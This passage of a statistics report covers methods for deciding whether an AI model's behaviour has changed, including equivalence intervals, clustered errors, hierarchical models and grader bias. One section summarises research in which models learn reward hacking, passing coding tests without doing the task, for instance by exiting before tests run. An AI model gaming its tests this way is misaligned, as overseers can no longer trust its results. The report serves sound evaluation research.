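Some changes can stay undecided no matter how many answers the team collects. *Confirming the Null* (2024) describes a hypothesis as confirmed when a sufficiently narrow interval lies fully within it. If the true change is exactly 1 pp, the boundary between negligible and important changes, any interval with that value in its interior contains both kinds. In a large test, the HDI contains the true change about 95% of the time, so the verdict is "undecided" about that often. The remaining 5% is split between the two definite verdicts, "changed" and "practically unchanged". A larger test doesn't help, because the HDI and the chance variation in its position shrink at the same rate.

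If the team keeps testing the model and checking the HDI, the interval will eventually drift to one side of the limit and produce a verdict that reflects only luck.

Changes close to the limit are nearly as difficult to judge. To have an 80% chance of accepting a true change of 0.9 pp, the team would need roughly 750,000 answers per version. It should set a maximum test size in advance and decide what to do if the verdict is still "undecided" at that point. The verdict usually matters little near the limit, since a rise of 1.01 pp does hardly more damage than one of 0.99 pp. The simplified table of losses doesn't reflect this, because its loss jumps from zero to $M$ at the limit.

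### A contest between three methods

In *Decisions About Equivalence*, Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues compared how often the interval rule, TOST and a Bayes factor misjudged whether a change was inside or outside the margins. They used two groups of 50, 100, 250 or 500 cases each, with true differences from 0 to 0.5 standard deviations and margins of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations. They tried three prior widths for the two Bayesian methods, and required the Bayes factor to exceed a threshold of 3 or 10 to count as evidence of equivalence. At a behaviour rate of 5%, the three margins would correspond to about 2.2, 4.4 and 6.5 percentage points.

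In small samples, TOST and the interval rule never found the groups equivalent, even when the true difference was zero. They generally needed more than 250 cases per group to be useful with the two wider margins, and even more with the narrowest. The Bayes factor found equivalence more often, whether or not the groups were truly equivalent. Linde and colleagues recommended the Bayes factor, especially for studies that can't collect much data.

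The formula for the minimum sample size explains the failures. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, a 95% interval can't fit inside the ROPE with fewer than about 190 cases per group. With a margin of 0.1, it needs about 770 per group, which is more than the largest sample in the study. TOST needs about 540 per group for that margin because it uses a 90% interval.

Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, objected that the comparison was unfair because the methods had different rates of false acceptance. They repeated it with 25,000 simulated data sets for each of 1,836 scenarios. They adjusted the share of the posterior in the HDI and the Bayes factor threshold so that all methods wrongly accepted equivalence at the same rate, either 5% or 50%, when the true difference was exactly at the margin. The calibrated Bayesian methods then performed almost identically to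 each other and to the best frequentist equivalence test, and the width of the prior no longer mattered. TOST remained weaker in small samples.

The Bayes factor's extra power came from accepting equivalence more easily. With its usual thresholds and the narrowest margin, it wrongly accepted equivalence more than 60% of the time in some scenarios. The uncalibrated interval rule made this error well under 5% of the time.

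To calibrate their rules to a false acceptance rate of 5%, Campbell and Gustafson had to use HDIs that held between 34% and 94% of the posterior, and Bayes factor thresholds between 4 and 196. A 34% HDI can lie inside the ROPE while as much as 66% of the posterior lies outside it. Such a rule keeps the false acceptance rate at 5% over many studies, but a team that believes its prior could accept "practically unchanged" while also believing that the model has probably changed.

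Campbell and Gustafson acknowledge that the Bayes factor has its own standard of success. Suppose that the prior probability of a negligible change is $q$ and that wrongly accepting it is $k$ times as damaging as wrongly failing to accept it. The average loss is smallest if the researcher accepts when the Bayes factor in favour of a negligible change exceeds

$$\frac{k(1-q)}{q}.$$

With the earlier cost ratio of 50, the Bayes factor threshold is 50 if the team considers a negligible change and a larger one equally likely beforehand, and about 5.6 if it gives a negligible change a prior probability of 90%. The conventional thresholds of 3 and 10 are right only for particular costs and priors.

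In *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* (2024), Linde and colleagues replied that calibrated methods have little bearing on practice, where researchers use the typical thresholds. That is a reasonable point about published studies, but it does little to support recommending the Bayes factor, because those same thresholds produce its high rate of false acceptances.

Both sides counted only whether a method accepted equivalence, so they treated "undecided" and "changed" as the same outcome. Göppert, Meyen and Franz, in *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes*, repeated the simulations and counted all three verdicts separately. They found that the Bayes factor was undecided more often when the groups differed by more than the margin than when they were equivalent, which biases it towards equivalence. Changing its thresholds symmetrically did not remove this bias. The interval rule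 and its confidence-interval counterpart did not have it. In a safety test, where missing a change is the more serious mistake, this favours the interval rule more than acceptance rates alone suggest.

In *Comparing Frequentist and Bayesian Hypothesis Tests Using Regions of Decision*, the same researchers propose that a test's users should state which verdict is most likely for each true effect. The invented team can work this out before testing. With a ROPE of ±1 pp and a standard error of 0.5 pp, the most likely verdict is "changed" for true changes above 1.98 pp and "undecided" for all smaller ones, so it is never "practically unchanged". With a standard error of 0.2 pp, the most likely verdict is "practically unchanged" up to 0.61 pp, "undecided" between 0.61 and 1.39 pp, and "changed" above that.

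## Prompts, repeated samples, training runs and graders

The sample sizes and error rates so far assume independent answers and a grader that makes no mistakes. In practice, developers often sample several answers to each prompt, write prompts in related groups, and use another AI model to grade the answers.

### Ten answers to one prompt

Suppose the invented team has only 100 harmful prompts and sends each one to the model 10 times. It gets 1,000 answers, but answers to the same prompt tend to agree, because some requests are easy to refuse and others are not. The *within-prompt correlation* $\rho$ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between prompts. With $N$ answers in total and $m$ per prompt, the test carries as much information as

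$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 1,000 answers are worth $1{,}000/5.5$, or about 182. Sampling each prompt 100 times instead of 10 raises that to 198, and no amount of further sampling takes it past 200. The team could get the same information by sending 200 different prompts once each.

This can change a clear verdict. In Comparison 3, harmful answers fell from 60 to 20 in 1,000, and the whole HDI lay beyond the ROPE of ±1 pp. If each set of 1,000 answers had come from a separate set of 100 prompts with this correlation, the standard error would be 2.3 times as large. The interval would then run from about −8 to 0 pp and overlap the ROPE, so the verdict would be "undecided".

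Miller handles such data with a *clustered standard error*, which is larger when scores rise and fall together within a group. In a large test it is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of questions and $D_c$ is the total for group $c$ of each score minus the average score. If the scores within groups are unrelated, these differences partly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they always agree, each group counts as one observation. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions were worth only about 1,030 independent ones. On a test that translates the same maths problems into several languages, the ratio was 1.88. It was only 1.10 on a third test, which also asks several questions per passage,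 so the team has to measure the correlation and can't assume it.

Research on misbehaving models often uses small sets of prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied how training on narrow bad advice makes a model behave badly in general, and sampled 50 answers to each of eight standard questions. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, those 400 answers would be worth about 16 independent ones. Nadaf therefore treats the prompt as the unit of analysis. Kaplan similarly groups paraphrases by question and resamples whole questions when computing uncertainty.

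All this assumes the team wants to generalise to other prompts like the ones in the test. If it cared only about those exact 100 prompts, differences between prompts would no longer count as error, and repeated sampling would keep improving the estimate.

Miller advises against removing random variation by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always pick the most likely word. In his example of a true-or-false test, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Temperature zero rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions and leaves the total variance no lower than with one random answer per question. Averaging four random answers per question would halve the total variance, and the team would still be measuring the model as people use it.

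### The same prompts before and after

The invented comparisons used new prompts for every test. If a team sends the same prompts to both versions, it can compare the answers prompt by prompt, and the new version won't look better just because its prompts were easier.

In Comparison 2, harmful answers fell from 60 to 38 in 1,000 after training. If both tests had used the same 1,000 prompts, 34 prompts might have got a harmful answer both times, 26 only before training and 4 only after it. The fall would still be 2.2 pp, but its standard error would drop from 0.96 to 0.54 pp. With a flat prior over the four possible outcomes for a prompt, the HDI would run from about −3.3 to −1.1 pp, and the verdict would change from "undecided" to "changed" with the same number of answers.

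The reduction in variance depends on the extent to which the same prompts are difficult for both versions. For an example in which the versions' scores have a correlation of 0.5, Miller puts the reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half.

Pairing also makes repeated samples more useful. If each of $n$ prompts gets $K$ answers from each version, the standard error of the change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x_2-x_1)+(v_1+v_2)/K}{n}},$$

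where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are a prompt's true rates of harmful answers before and after, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the average variances of a single answer around those rates. When the versions are similar, $x_2-x_1$ varies little between prompts. Most of the remaining error is then the randomness of the answers, which repeated sampling reduces.

In the earlier example, with 100 prompts, 10 answers each and a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, the difference between versions has a standard error of about 2.5 pp at a rate of 6% if each version gets a separate set of prompts. The standard error falls to 1.1 pp if both versions get the same prompts and their rates on those prompts have a correlation of 0.9. This is the same as with 1,000 independent answers per version. Wang reports that a paired comparison on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, has a standard error of about 4 pp with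 one answer per problem, and 1 to 2 pp when many answers are averaged.

The team can't tell from pairing whether the result holds for other prompts. For example, if the training data contained the test prompts, the model may have learned to refuse those prompts and few others.

### Error bars for small tests

Miller's error bars rely on the *central limit theorem*, by which the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve. His 2024 paper did much to bring error bars into AI testing but left open how many scores are enough. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the method needs at least a few hundred scores. Many newer tests have fewer, because good questions are expensive to write and a large benchmark may consist of small, dissimilar parts.

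One study simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, for which the true rate was known, and counted how often each kind of interval contained that rate. Even with 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Resampling the data didn't solve the problem. The Bayesian interval with a flat prior worked well, and so did the *Wilson interval*, a frequentist formula designed for rates. The simulation favoured the Bayesian interval, since the true rates came from the same flat distribution that it uses as a prior. The Wilson interval uses no prior and did about as well, so its result is better evidence that the standard formula is at fault.

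The standard formula is much less reliable for rare behaviours than it is on average. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is 1%, the standard 95% interval from 100 prompts contains that rate only about 63% of the time, mainly because the interval has zero width when none of the answers is harmful. The equal-tailed credible interval with a flat prior contains the true rate about 92% of the time.

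Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions and found that Miller's clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. They disagree little with Miller about large tests, and his advice to pair prompts applies at any size. For tests with few prompts or few groups, they recommend Bayesian models, which can represent the groups directly.

### Hierarchical models

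A *hierarchical model* estimates related groups together. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has published a framework for such models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, begin with one model tested in several domains, such as coding and reasoning. If domain $j$ has $n_j$ questions and $y_j$ correct answers, the core of their statistical model is

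$$y_j\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(n_j,p_j),\qquad \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}=\alpha_j,\qquad \alpha_j\sim\mathrm{Normal}(\mu,\sigma).$$

The first part describes the random variation in the number of correct answers. The second converts each success rate $p_j$ to log odds, and the third treats the domains as draws from a common distribution with centre $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. Both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ have priors, and the program estimates them together with the success rates.

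The common distribution leads to *partial pooling*, in which each group's estimate moves towards the average of all groups, and moves further the less data the group has. In an invented example, rates of harmful answers average 5% across categories of request and typically vary by 2 percentage points between categories. The model answers harmfully to 100 of 1,000 requests about fraud and 2 of 20 about weapons, so both observed rates are 10%. The weighting formula for a normal prior gives estimates of 9.1% for fraud and 5.4% for weapons.

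Pooling protects the team from overreacting to two answers. But if training went wrong in the weapons category, an average dominated by milder categories would hide the problem. A team can reduce this risk by testing the most serious categories more heavily or analysing them separately.

Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. They estimated success rates of 47% for coding (HDI 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (HDI 83% to 85%). A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domains, which is sensible if the domains are equally important, though averaging the two percentages would give much the same result.

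They warn that conventional standard errors are much narrower than their HDIs and could make people overconfident. The comparison is unfair because a band of one standard error on each side is only about a 68% interval. The conventional 95% interval for coding runs from about 44% to 50%, almost the same as the HDI. With more than a thousand questions per domain, pooling barely affects the domain estimates.

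The prior for $\sigma$ has the largest effect on small tests. In this example, the prior implies that the domains differ by only about 0.1 in log odds, or 2.5 pp near a rate of 50%. Luettgau and colleagues present the framework as suitable for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. If the model had got 9 of 20 coding questions and 17 of 20 reasoning questions right, this prior would shrink the observed gap of 40 pp to roughly 2 pp. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors before the analysis, which would reveal this problem.

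Their second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks in two domains, and adds levels by pooling each benchmark's estimate towards its domain and each domain's towards its model. The two models' HDIs did not overlap on one coding benchmark (34% to 40% and 47% to 53%) and one reasoning benchmark (75% to 78% and 80% to 83%). Conventional t tests found differences on the same two benchmarks.

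The third example concerns repeated attempts. Four models tried the 165 tasks in GAIA, a test of AI agents that use tools, about 10 times each. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. A binomial model with one success rate per group can't reproduce this pattern, so Luettgau and colleagues gave each task its own rate, drawn from a Beta distribution with settings $p\varphi$ and $(1-p)\varphi$. The result is called a *beta-binomial model*, and its within-task correlation is

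$$\rho=\frac{1}{\varphi+1}.$$

A $\varphi$ of 1 gives the correlation of 0.5 in the team's example. The beta-binomial model predicted the data better, and it doesn't count ten identical outcomes as ten separate pieces of evidence.

### Verdicts from two separate intervals

Luettgau and colleagues also propose a rule for deciding whether two AI models perform differently. It uses the HDI of each model's own success rate:

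- If the two HDIs do not overlap, the models perform differently.
- If they overlap partly, the result is inconclusive.
- If the wider HDI contains the whole of the narrower one, the models perform equivalently.

This compares two intervals with each other and has no ROPE. Kruschke's HDI+ROPE rule looks similar, but it compares the interval for the difference with a range of negligible differences (the ROPE). The distinction matters most when judging equivalence.

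Suppose one model gets 5 of 10 questions right and another gets 500 of 1,000. With flat priors, the first model's HDI runs from about 23% to 77% and the second's from 47% to 53%. The first interval contains the second, so under the overlap rule the models count as equivalent. Yet the HDI for the difference runs from about −27 to +27 pp. The verdict would be the same if the first model had got any number from 3 to 7 right. A wide interval, which reflects a lack of data, counts here as evidence that the models are the same.

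Good data make equivalence harder to show. If two models get 500 and 501 of 1,000 questions right, their intervals are almost equally wide but slightly offset, so neither contains the other and the verdict is "inconclusive". The verdict is the same if each model answers a million questions and their scores differ by 0.1 percentage points.

| Invented result | Separate HDIs | Overlap rule | HDI+ROPE rule (±1 pp) |
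|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison 1 | Overlap partly | Inconclusive | Undecided |
| Comparison 2 | Overlap partly | Inconclusive | Undecided |
| Comparison 3 | Do not overlap | Different | Changed |
| Comparison 4 | Overlap partly | Inconclusive | Practically unchanged |
| 5 of 10 against 500 of 1,000 | One contains the other | Equivalent | Undecided |

In Comparison 4, with 20,000 answers on each side, the intervals run from 4.7% to 5.3% and from 4.2% to 4.8%. The overlap rule can't establish practical equivalence here, even though this is the clearest case of it in the set.

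The overlap rule is less likely to report a difference that isn't real. Two equally wide 95% intervals separate only when the gap between the estimates is at least 41% larger than the gap needed for the interval of the difference to exclude zero. If the models are equal, the intervals separate about 0.6% of the time. However, the rule also misses more real differences, and it loses much of the benefit of pairing because it uses a separate interval for each model.

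The July 2025 version of the paper contains the rule, but none of its three worked examples uses it to declare equivalence. The AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a summary for general readers, omits the rule. The home page of the HiBayES software describes the package as an implementation of the paper's methods and mentions neither a ROPE nor a different rule for verdicts.

Users can avoid the problem without changing the statistical model. The model's output includes jointly simulated values of both success rates, so users can compute the HDI of the difference and compare it with a ROPE.

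### One checkpoint or a training method

A *checkpoint* is a saved version of a model. So far, this report has covered whether two checkpoints behave differently, which a developer needs to know before a release. The claim that a training method makes models safer is broader. Training also involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so a second run of the same method may produce a model that behaves differently. More test answers from the first run's checkpoint don't measure that variation.

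Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, handle this by repeating their training runs. A model is *reward hacking* when it earns a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program exit before its tests run. Models that learn to do this in training can also misbehave in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny tested whether *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which is training on invented documents that present some claim as true, could prevent this wider misbehaviour. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that portray reward hacking as acceptable and useful. Then they taught it to hack coding tests in four separate runs, and did the same in five runs with models that had not seen the documents.

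The documents made the misbehaviour worse. Misalignment scores, averaged over ten measures, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs without them. The error bars in the main results came from pooling the test conversations of all the runs in a condition. Jose and Stastny point out that this can understate the variation between runs, so they repeated the analysis with one score per run.

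They used an *exact permutation test*, which calculates how often shuffling the condition labels among the runs would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. There are 126 ways to choose which four of the nine runs carry the "documents" label. The actual arrangement was the most extreme, so the p-value is $1/126$, or 0.008. That is the lowest p-value these nine runs could have given, however many conversations each run included. With three runs per condition there are only 20 arrangements, and the two most extreme mirror each other, so a two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.10.

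The four runs in this analysis appear to start from a single document-trained model. If so, they show how much results vary when the reward-hacking stage is repeated, but not how much they would vary if the document training were repeated too.

The interval rule needs repeated training runs as well. Suppose the true effect of the invented safety training varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 pp. Even if the team measured every run perfectly, five runs would give a 95% interval for the average effect of about ±1.2 pp. The team would need seven runs for the interval to fit inside a ROPE of ±1 pp, and even then the observed average would have to be close to zero. With a single run, the team can't estimate the variation between runs.

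A hierarchical model can include training runs as another level. If $\delta_r$ is the change produced by run $r$, the model is

$$\delta_r\sim\mathrm{Normal}(\delta,\tau),$$

where $\delta$ is the method's average effect and $\tau$ is the variation between runs. A decision about releasing one checkpoint depends on its own $\delta_r$, and a claim about the method depends on $\delta$. Someone who plans to train a new model this way needs both $\delta$ and $\tau$, because a method that works on average may still backfire in the next run. With only four or five runs, the prior for $\tau$ has a strong influence on the result.

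### Grader error

In most large tests another AI model decides which answers are harmful. Let $s$ be the share of harmful answers that this grader catches and $f$ its *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. If the true rate of harmful answers is $\theta$, the share it flags is

$$q=s\theta+f(1-\theta).$$

Suppose the grader catches every harmful answer, and 5% of the model's answers are harmful both before and after training. After training, the model's refusals explain the danger in more detail. The grader mistakes some of these explanations for harmful answers, and its false-positive rate rises from 1% to 2%. The flagged share then rises from 5.95% to 6.9%, although the model gives harmful answers no more often than before.

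A larger test makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. With 20,000 answers on each side, the interval for the apparent rise runs from 0.5 to 1.4 pp. A significance test would reject zero change, and with a ROPE of ±0.4 pp the interval rule would give "changed". The same error can hide an improvement. If the true rate had fallen from 5% to 4%, the flagged share would have moved only from 5.95% to 5.92%.

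The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* lists biases that studies have found in AI graders, which tend to favour longer answers, particular styles or keywords, and answers from models in their own family. An intervention can easily change length and style, so the grader's error rate may differ between the two versions being compared.

Grading scales add another risk. In Nadaf's study, a judge model scored answers from 0 to 100, and sufficiently coherent answers that scored below 30 for alignment counted as misaligned. The judge used only about ten values, so the misalignment rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score. A slight shift in its scoring could move many answers across the threshold.

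If a team knows $s$ and $f$ for each version, it can solve for the true rate:

$$\theta=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

The grader's error rates have to be estimated from answers that people have graded, ideally without knowing which version produced them. Detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% with 80% probability takes about 2,300 human-graded harmless answers per version. For rare behaviours, it is often less work to have people check every flagged answer. In the example with 20,000 answers per version, they would check about 1,190 from before the training and 1,380 from after it. This removes the false positives but doesn't recover any harmful answers the grader missed.

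Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, build the grader into the statistical model. Each grade depends on properties of the grader, such as whether it is a person or an AI, and on properties of the answer, such as its length or the model that wrote it. For a before-and-after test, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{flag})}{1-P(\text{flag})}=\beta_0+\beta_1A+\beta_2G+\beta_3AG,$$

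where $A$ is 1 for answers written after the intervention and $G$ is 1 for grades from the AI. If people grade accurately, $\beta_1$ measures the change in behaviour. $\beta_2$ measures how much more readily the AI grader flagged answers before the intervention, and $\beta_3$ measures how far that tendency shifted afterwards. Without human grades for both versions, the data can't separate $\beta_1$ from $\beta_3$.

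Extra training runs don't remove a judge's bias either. Jose and Stastny used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge in all their misalignment tests. If the documents had changed the models' style in a way that raised this judge's misalignment scores, every run trained on them would have scored too high, and the permutation test would still have given a p-value of 0.008.

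## Where these rules are used

Researchers who report a ROPE may have applied Kruschke's rule, computed the posterior probability inside the range, or checked whether a confidence interval fits within it. The same data can pass one rule and fail another, so readers need to check which one the researchers applied.

### Comparing classifiers

Corani and colleagues wanted to know whether two classifiers are equally accurate across many data sets. They couldn't use Kruschke's 2013 replacement for the t test, because it assumes independent observations. Researchers usually measure a classifier's accuracy by *cross-validation*, in which they split a data set into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test set. Any two of the ten training sets share eight-ninths of their examples, so the ten results are correlated. A common approximation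 sets the correlation to one divided by the number of parts. For ten runs of tenfold cross-validation, that correlation makes the standard error about 3.5 times as large as it would be for 100 independent results.

Their statistical model has one level for the results within each data set and another for the differences between data sets. It can therefore predict the difference in accuracy on a data set that nobody has tried yet. The verdict doesn't involve an HDI:

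1. Draw from the posterior one possible distribution of accuracy differences across data sets.
2. Compute the probability, under that distribution, that the next difference is below −1 pp, within ±1 pp or above +1 pp.
3. Record which of these three outcomes is the most probable.
4. Repeat this 4,000 times. If "within ±1 pp" was the most probable outcome in more than 95% of the draws, declare the classifiers practically equivalent. The same threshold applies to the other two outcomes.

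In one example draw, the probability is 5% that one classifier is better, 67% that the two are practically equivalent and 28% that the other is better. The rule counts only the most probable outcome, so this draw adds one to the count for practical equivalence and the 28% is ignored. This can produce a misleading verdict when the difference between classifiers varies a lot across data sets. Suppose the differences follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.9 pp. Then 40% of data sets show a difference within ±1 pp, 30% favour one classifier by more than that, and 30% favour the other. With enough data to establish this distribution, "within ±1 pp" would be the most probable outcome in every draw. The rule would then declare practical equivalence with a probability of 100%, although the classifiers differ by more than 1 pp on 60% of data sets. A safety team that applied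 the rule to categories of harmful request instead of data sets could overlook a serious rise in almost a third of its categories.

Corani and colleagues note that their test rejects equality less readily than the usual significance test, so it is more likely to miss a real difference. They consider this less of a problem than it would be with a p-value, because a reader can interpret a posterior probability of 80% even though it falls short of the threshold.

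### Language-processing research

The 2019 paper by Sadeqi Azer and colleagues used a form of Kruschke's rule and introduced HDIs and the ROPE to researchers who compare language systems. They also released HyBayes, a software package that runs such analyses on the field's common measures.

Their survey of 55 researchers suggests that many saw no need to change. About 86% expressed fair to complete confidence in interpreting p-values, but only a small percentage correctly answered a basic question about one. They also found no HDIs in the published papers they counted, but that count covers only 2018 and is too old to describe practice in 2026.

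They advise choosing a prior that suits the audience as well as the analyst. They recommend a flat prior for a broad audience and suggest a Beta(9, 3) distribution for readers who already expect an accuracy of around 75%. The Beta(9, 3) prior carries about as much weight as a dozen earlier answers, so it would hardly move an interval based on 2,376 questions but would matter for a test with 20.

### Autorank and its three probabilities

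Software has made these rules easy to run and often supplies the margin, as bayestestR does. Autorank, a package Steffen Herbold published in 2020, compares many systems over many tasks. For each pair of systems, its Bayesian analysis gives the posterior probabilities that the first is better, that the second is better, and that the two are practically equivalent. Users typically require one of these probabilities to reach 95% and otherwise leave the pair undecided.

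With flat priors and a ROPE of ±1 pp, the same threshold gives these verdicts on the invented team's results:

| Invented result | Fall of more than 1 pp | Change within ±1 pp | Rise of more than 1 pp | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison 1 | 62% | 20% | 18% | Undecided |
| Comparison 2 | 89% | 11% | Under 0.1% | Undecided |
| Comparison 3 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Practically zero | Changed |
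| Comparison 4 | 1% | 99% | Practically zero | Practically unchanged |
| 1 of 5, then 1 of 5 | 48% | 4% | 48% | Undecided |

The first four verdicts match those of the HDI+ROPE rule. In the last row, the posterior-mass rule from Kruschke's supplement wrongly gives a verdict of change. Requiring 95% of the posterior to lie on one particular side of the ROPE prevents this mistake.

### The SELU benchmark

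In *SELU*, Peña and Herbold (2025) used Autorank to compare language models on software engineering tasks that involve text rather than code, such as deciding whether a user's message reports a bug. They fine-tuned 22 open models, prompted two commercial ones (GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and added two simple baselines. They used the models' scores on 20 tasks for the statistical comparison.

Eighteen of the fine-tuned models had average scores between 0.709 and 0.755 out of 1. The top model, GPT-2 xl, had a posterior probability of more than 90% of beating most second-tier models, but only 53% to 71% for four of them. Peña and Herbold concede that they can't make firm claims here. The line between their top two tiers is therefore largely a matter of judgement. The gap between the better fine-tuned models and those scoring 0.625 or less did pass the threshold.

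They attribute much of the uncertainty to the large variation in each model's scores between tasks. In a paired comparison, however, that variation partly cancels. If two models both do badly on the hard tasks and well on the easy ones, the gap between them can still be steady. The verdict is limited by how much that gap varies from task to task.

The margin is a bigger problem. The paper defines it as

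$$\pm 0.1\,d, \qquad d=\frac{\bar x_A-\bar x_B}{s},$$

where $\bar x_A$ and $\bar x_B$ are the two models' average scores and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. Taken literally, the margin grows and shrinks with the observed gap. Every model's standard deviation is at least 0.128, so the margin is never more than about 78% of the gap. Two models with almost identical averages would still differ by more than their own margin, and the analysis could hardly ever find them equivalent.

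The formula may be a mistake for $\pm 0.1\,s$, Kruschke's fallback of half a small effect. The choice matters even for the two best models. Their averages differ by 0.008, which is outside the literal formula's margin of 0.006 but inside the fallback's margin of 0.013.

### Steering and detecting features

In *steering*, researchers change a model's behaviour by altering its internal computations in a direction linked to a concept, such as whether a pronoun is male or female. They can also use such directions to detect the concept. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compared six ways of finding these directions in ten open models on 15 tasks. They also included *sparse autoencoders*, which learn a large dictionary of internal features without being given a target concept.

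Drechsel and Herbold compared methods for detection and steering using Autorank, with a ROPE of ±0.01 and a threshold of 95%. A method based on the model's internal activations was best at detection. Three methods based on gradients, which measure how the model's error would change if its activations or parameters changed slightly, were best at steering between two opposed classes. The comparison did not establish that any of these three was better than the others or equivalent to them, so Drechsel and Herbold call them "statistically unresolved from one another".

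The same margin of 0.01 was used on two quite different scales. A detection score can be as high as 1. The steering score is the average change in the probability of the target behaviour, and for sparse autoencoders it was only about 0.05, so the margin was a fifth of the effect. The description of the statistical analysis gives no reason for choosing 0.01.

Drechsel and Herbold count each combination of a model and a task as one observation, which gives 100 observations for steering between opposed classes. This avoids treating thousands of test examples as independent. But the observations come from only ten models and ten tasks. A method that happens to suit one model may do well on all ten tasks with that model, and an analysis that ignores this will understate the uncertainty.

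The study also uses a margin separate from Autorank. Strong steering can damage a model's general language ability, so Drechsel and Herbold allowed only steering strengths that kept a language score at 99% or more of its original value. This resembles a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1%, but it compares two measured scores without allowing for chance. They then chose the strongest effect among the settings that passed. This tends to favour settings close to the limit, including some whose true loss is slightly more than 1%.

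### Explanations and placebos

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written explanations help people judge a forecasting model's predictions. A language model wrote the explanations, and two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for the human readers. In one experiment, these readers estimated how far off a forecast of household electricity use was by choosing one of four error ranges. They received no explanation, the right explanation, or, as a placebo, an explanation written for a different week.

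They chose the right range 45.0% of the time with no explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the placebo. None of the differences was statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues recognised that this doesn't show there was no effect, so they also computed the posterior mass in a ROPE of ±0.18 on the log-odds scale, requiring 95% for practical equivalence. The mass was 43.1% for real explanations compared with placebos, so they did not claim equivalence.

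They describe the result as consistent with no meaningful difference, but it is at least as consistent with a meaningful one. The 95% credible interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.71 to 1.94. This implies a probability of about 48% that real explanations raise the odds of a correct answer by more than the margin, and about 8% that placebos do. Even if the estimated difference had been zero, they would have needed nearly eight times as much data to get 95% of the posterior into the ROPE. The HDI+ROPE rule would also leave this comparison undecided.

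The value 0.18 is a tenth of the standard deviation of the logistic distribution, $\pi/\sqrt{3}$, so the range matches Kruschke's fallback converted to log odds. The change it allows in percentage points depends on the starting rate. It is a little over 4 pp in either direction at 40%, and less than 1 pp at 5%. A safety team using this range for a behaviour rate of 5% would therefore get a margin close to the invented team's ±1 pp.

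In another experiment, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the forecasting model's inputs so that its predictions became unreliable. Readers flagged 30% of these predictions when shown no explanation, but only 15% when shown one. The credible interval for the extra effect of explanations on corrupted cases was an odds ratio of 0.04 to 0.37, far outside the ROPE. An explanation that makes no measurable difference on ordinary cases can still do harm on unusual ones, and an equivalence test on the ordinary cases would not detect that harm.

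### Monitoring models in use

The documentation for NannyML's cloud product describes Kruschke's HDI+ROPE rule as part of the product's "probabilistic model evaluation", with the added requirement that the HDI first narrow to a preset width. If the interval then overlaps a limit of the ROPE, the user can accept an inconclusive result or collect more data.

More data is easy to collect when a model is already in use, but the model's behaviour may change during collection. Suppose a chatbot's error rate is 5% for 9,000 answers and then jumps to 8% for the next 1,000. The combined rate is 5.3%, with an interval from about 4.9% to 5.7%. With a ROPE from 4% to 6%, the verdict is "practically unchanged", although the chatbot now makes 60% more errors. Anyone using the rule for monitoring therefore has to choose how far back the data should go. A shorter period catches changes sooner but gives wider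 intervals and more undecided verdicts.

### Safety evaluations

Safety researchers use various methods to judge whether a model's behaviour has changed. For example, Jose and Stastny use a permutation test, Chun and Elkins use a margin of ±3 percentage points, and the HiBayES paper uses an overlap rule. These few papers can't show how common each method is or how AI developers decide about their own releases.

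In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design, five times each. The requests came in sets of three that described nearly the same task for different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins. The study reports refusal rates with Wilson intervals and tests differences between versions of a model with p-values, which don't show whether a difference is large enough to matter.

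Three of the models were successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Weidener and colleagues call versions 4.5 and 4.6 "statistically indistinguishable", with a p-value of 0.683. They used *McNemar's test*, which considers only the cases in which two versions behave differently. If $b$ cases differ in one direction and $c$ in the other, the test statistic is

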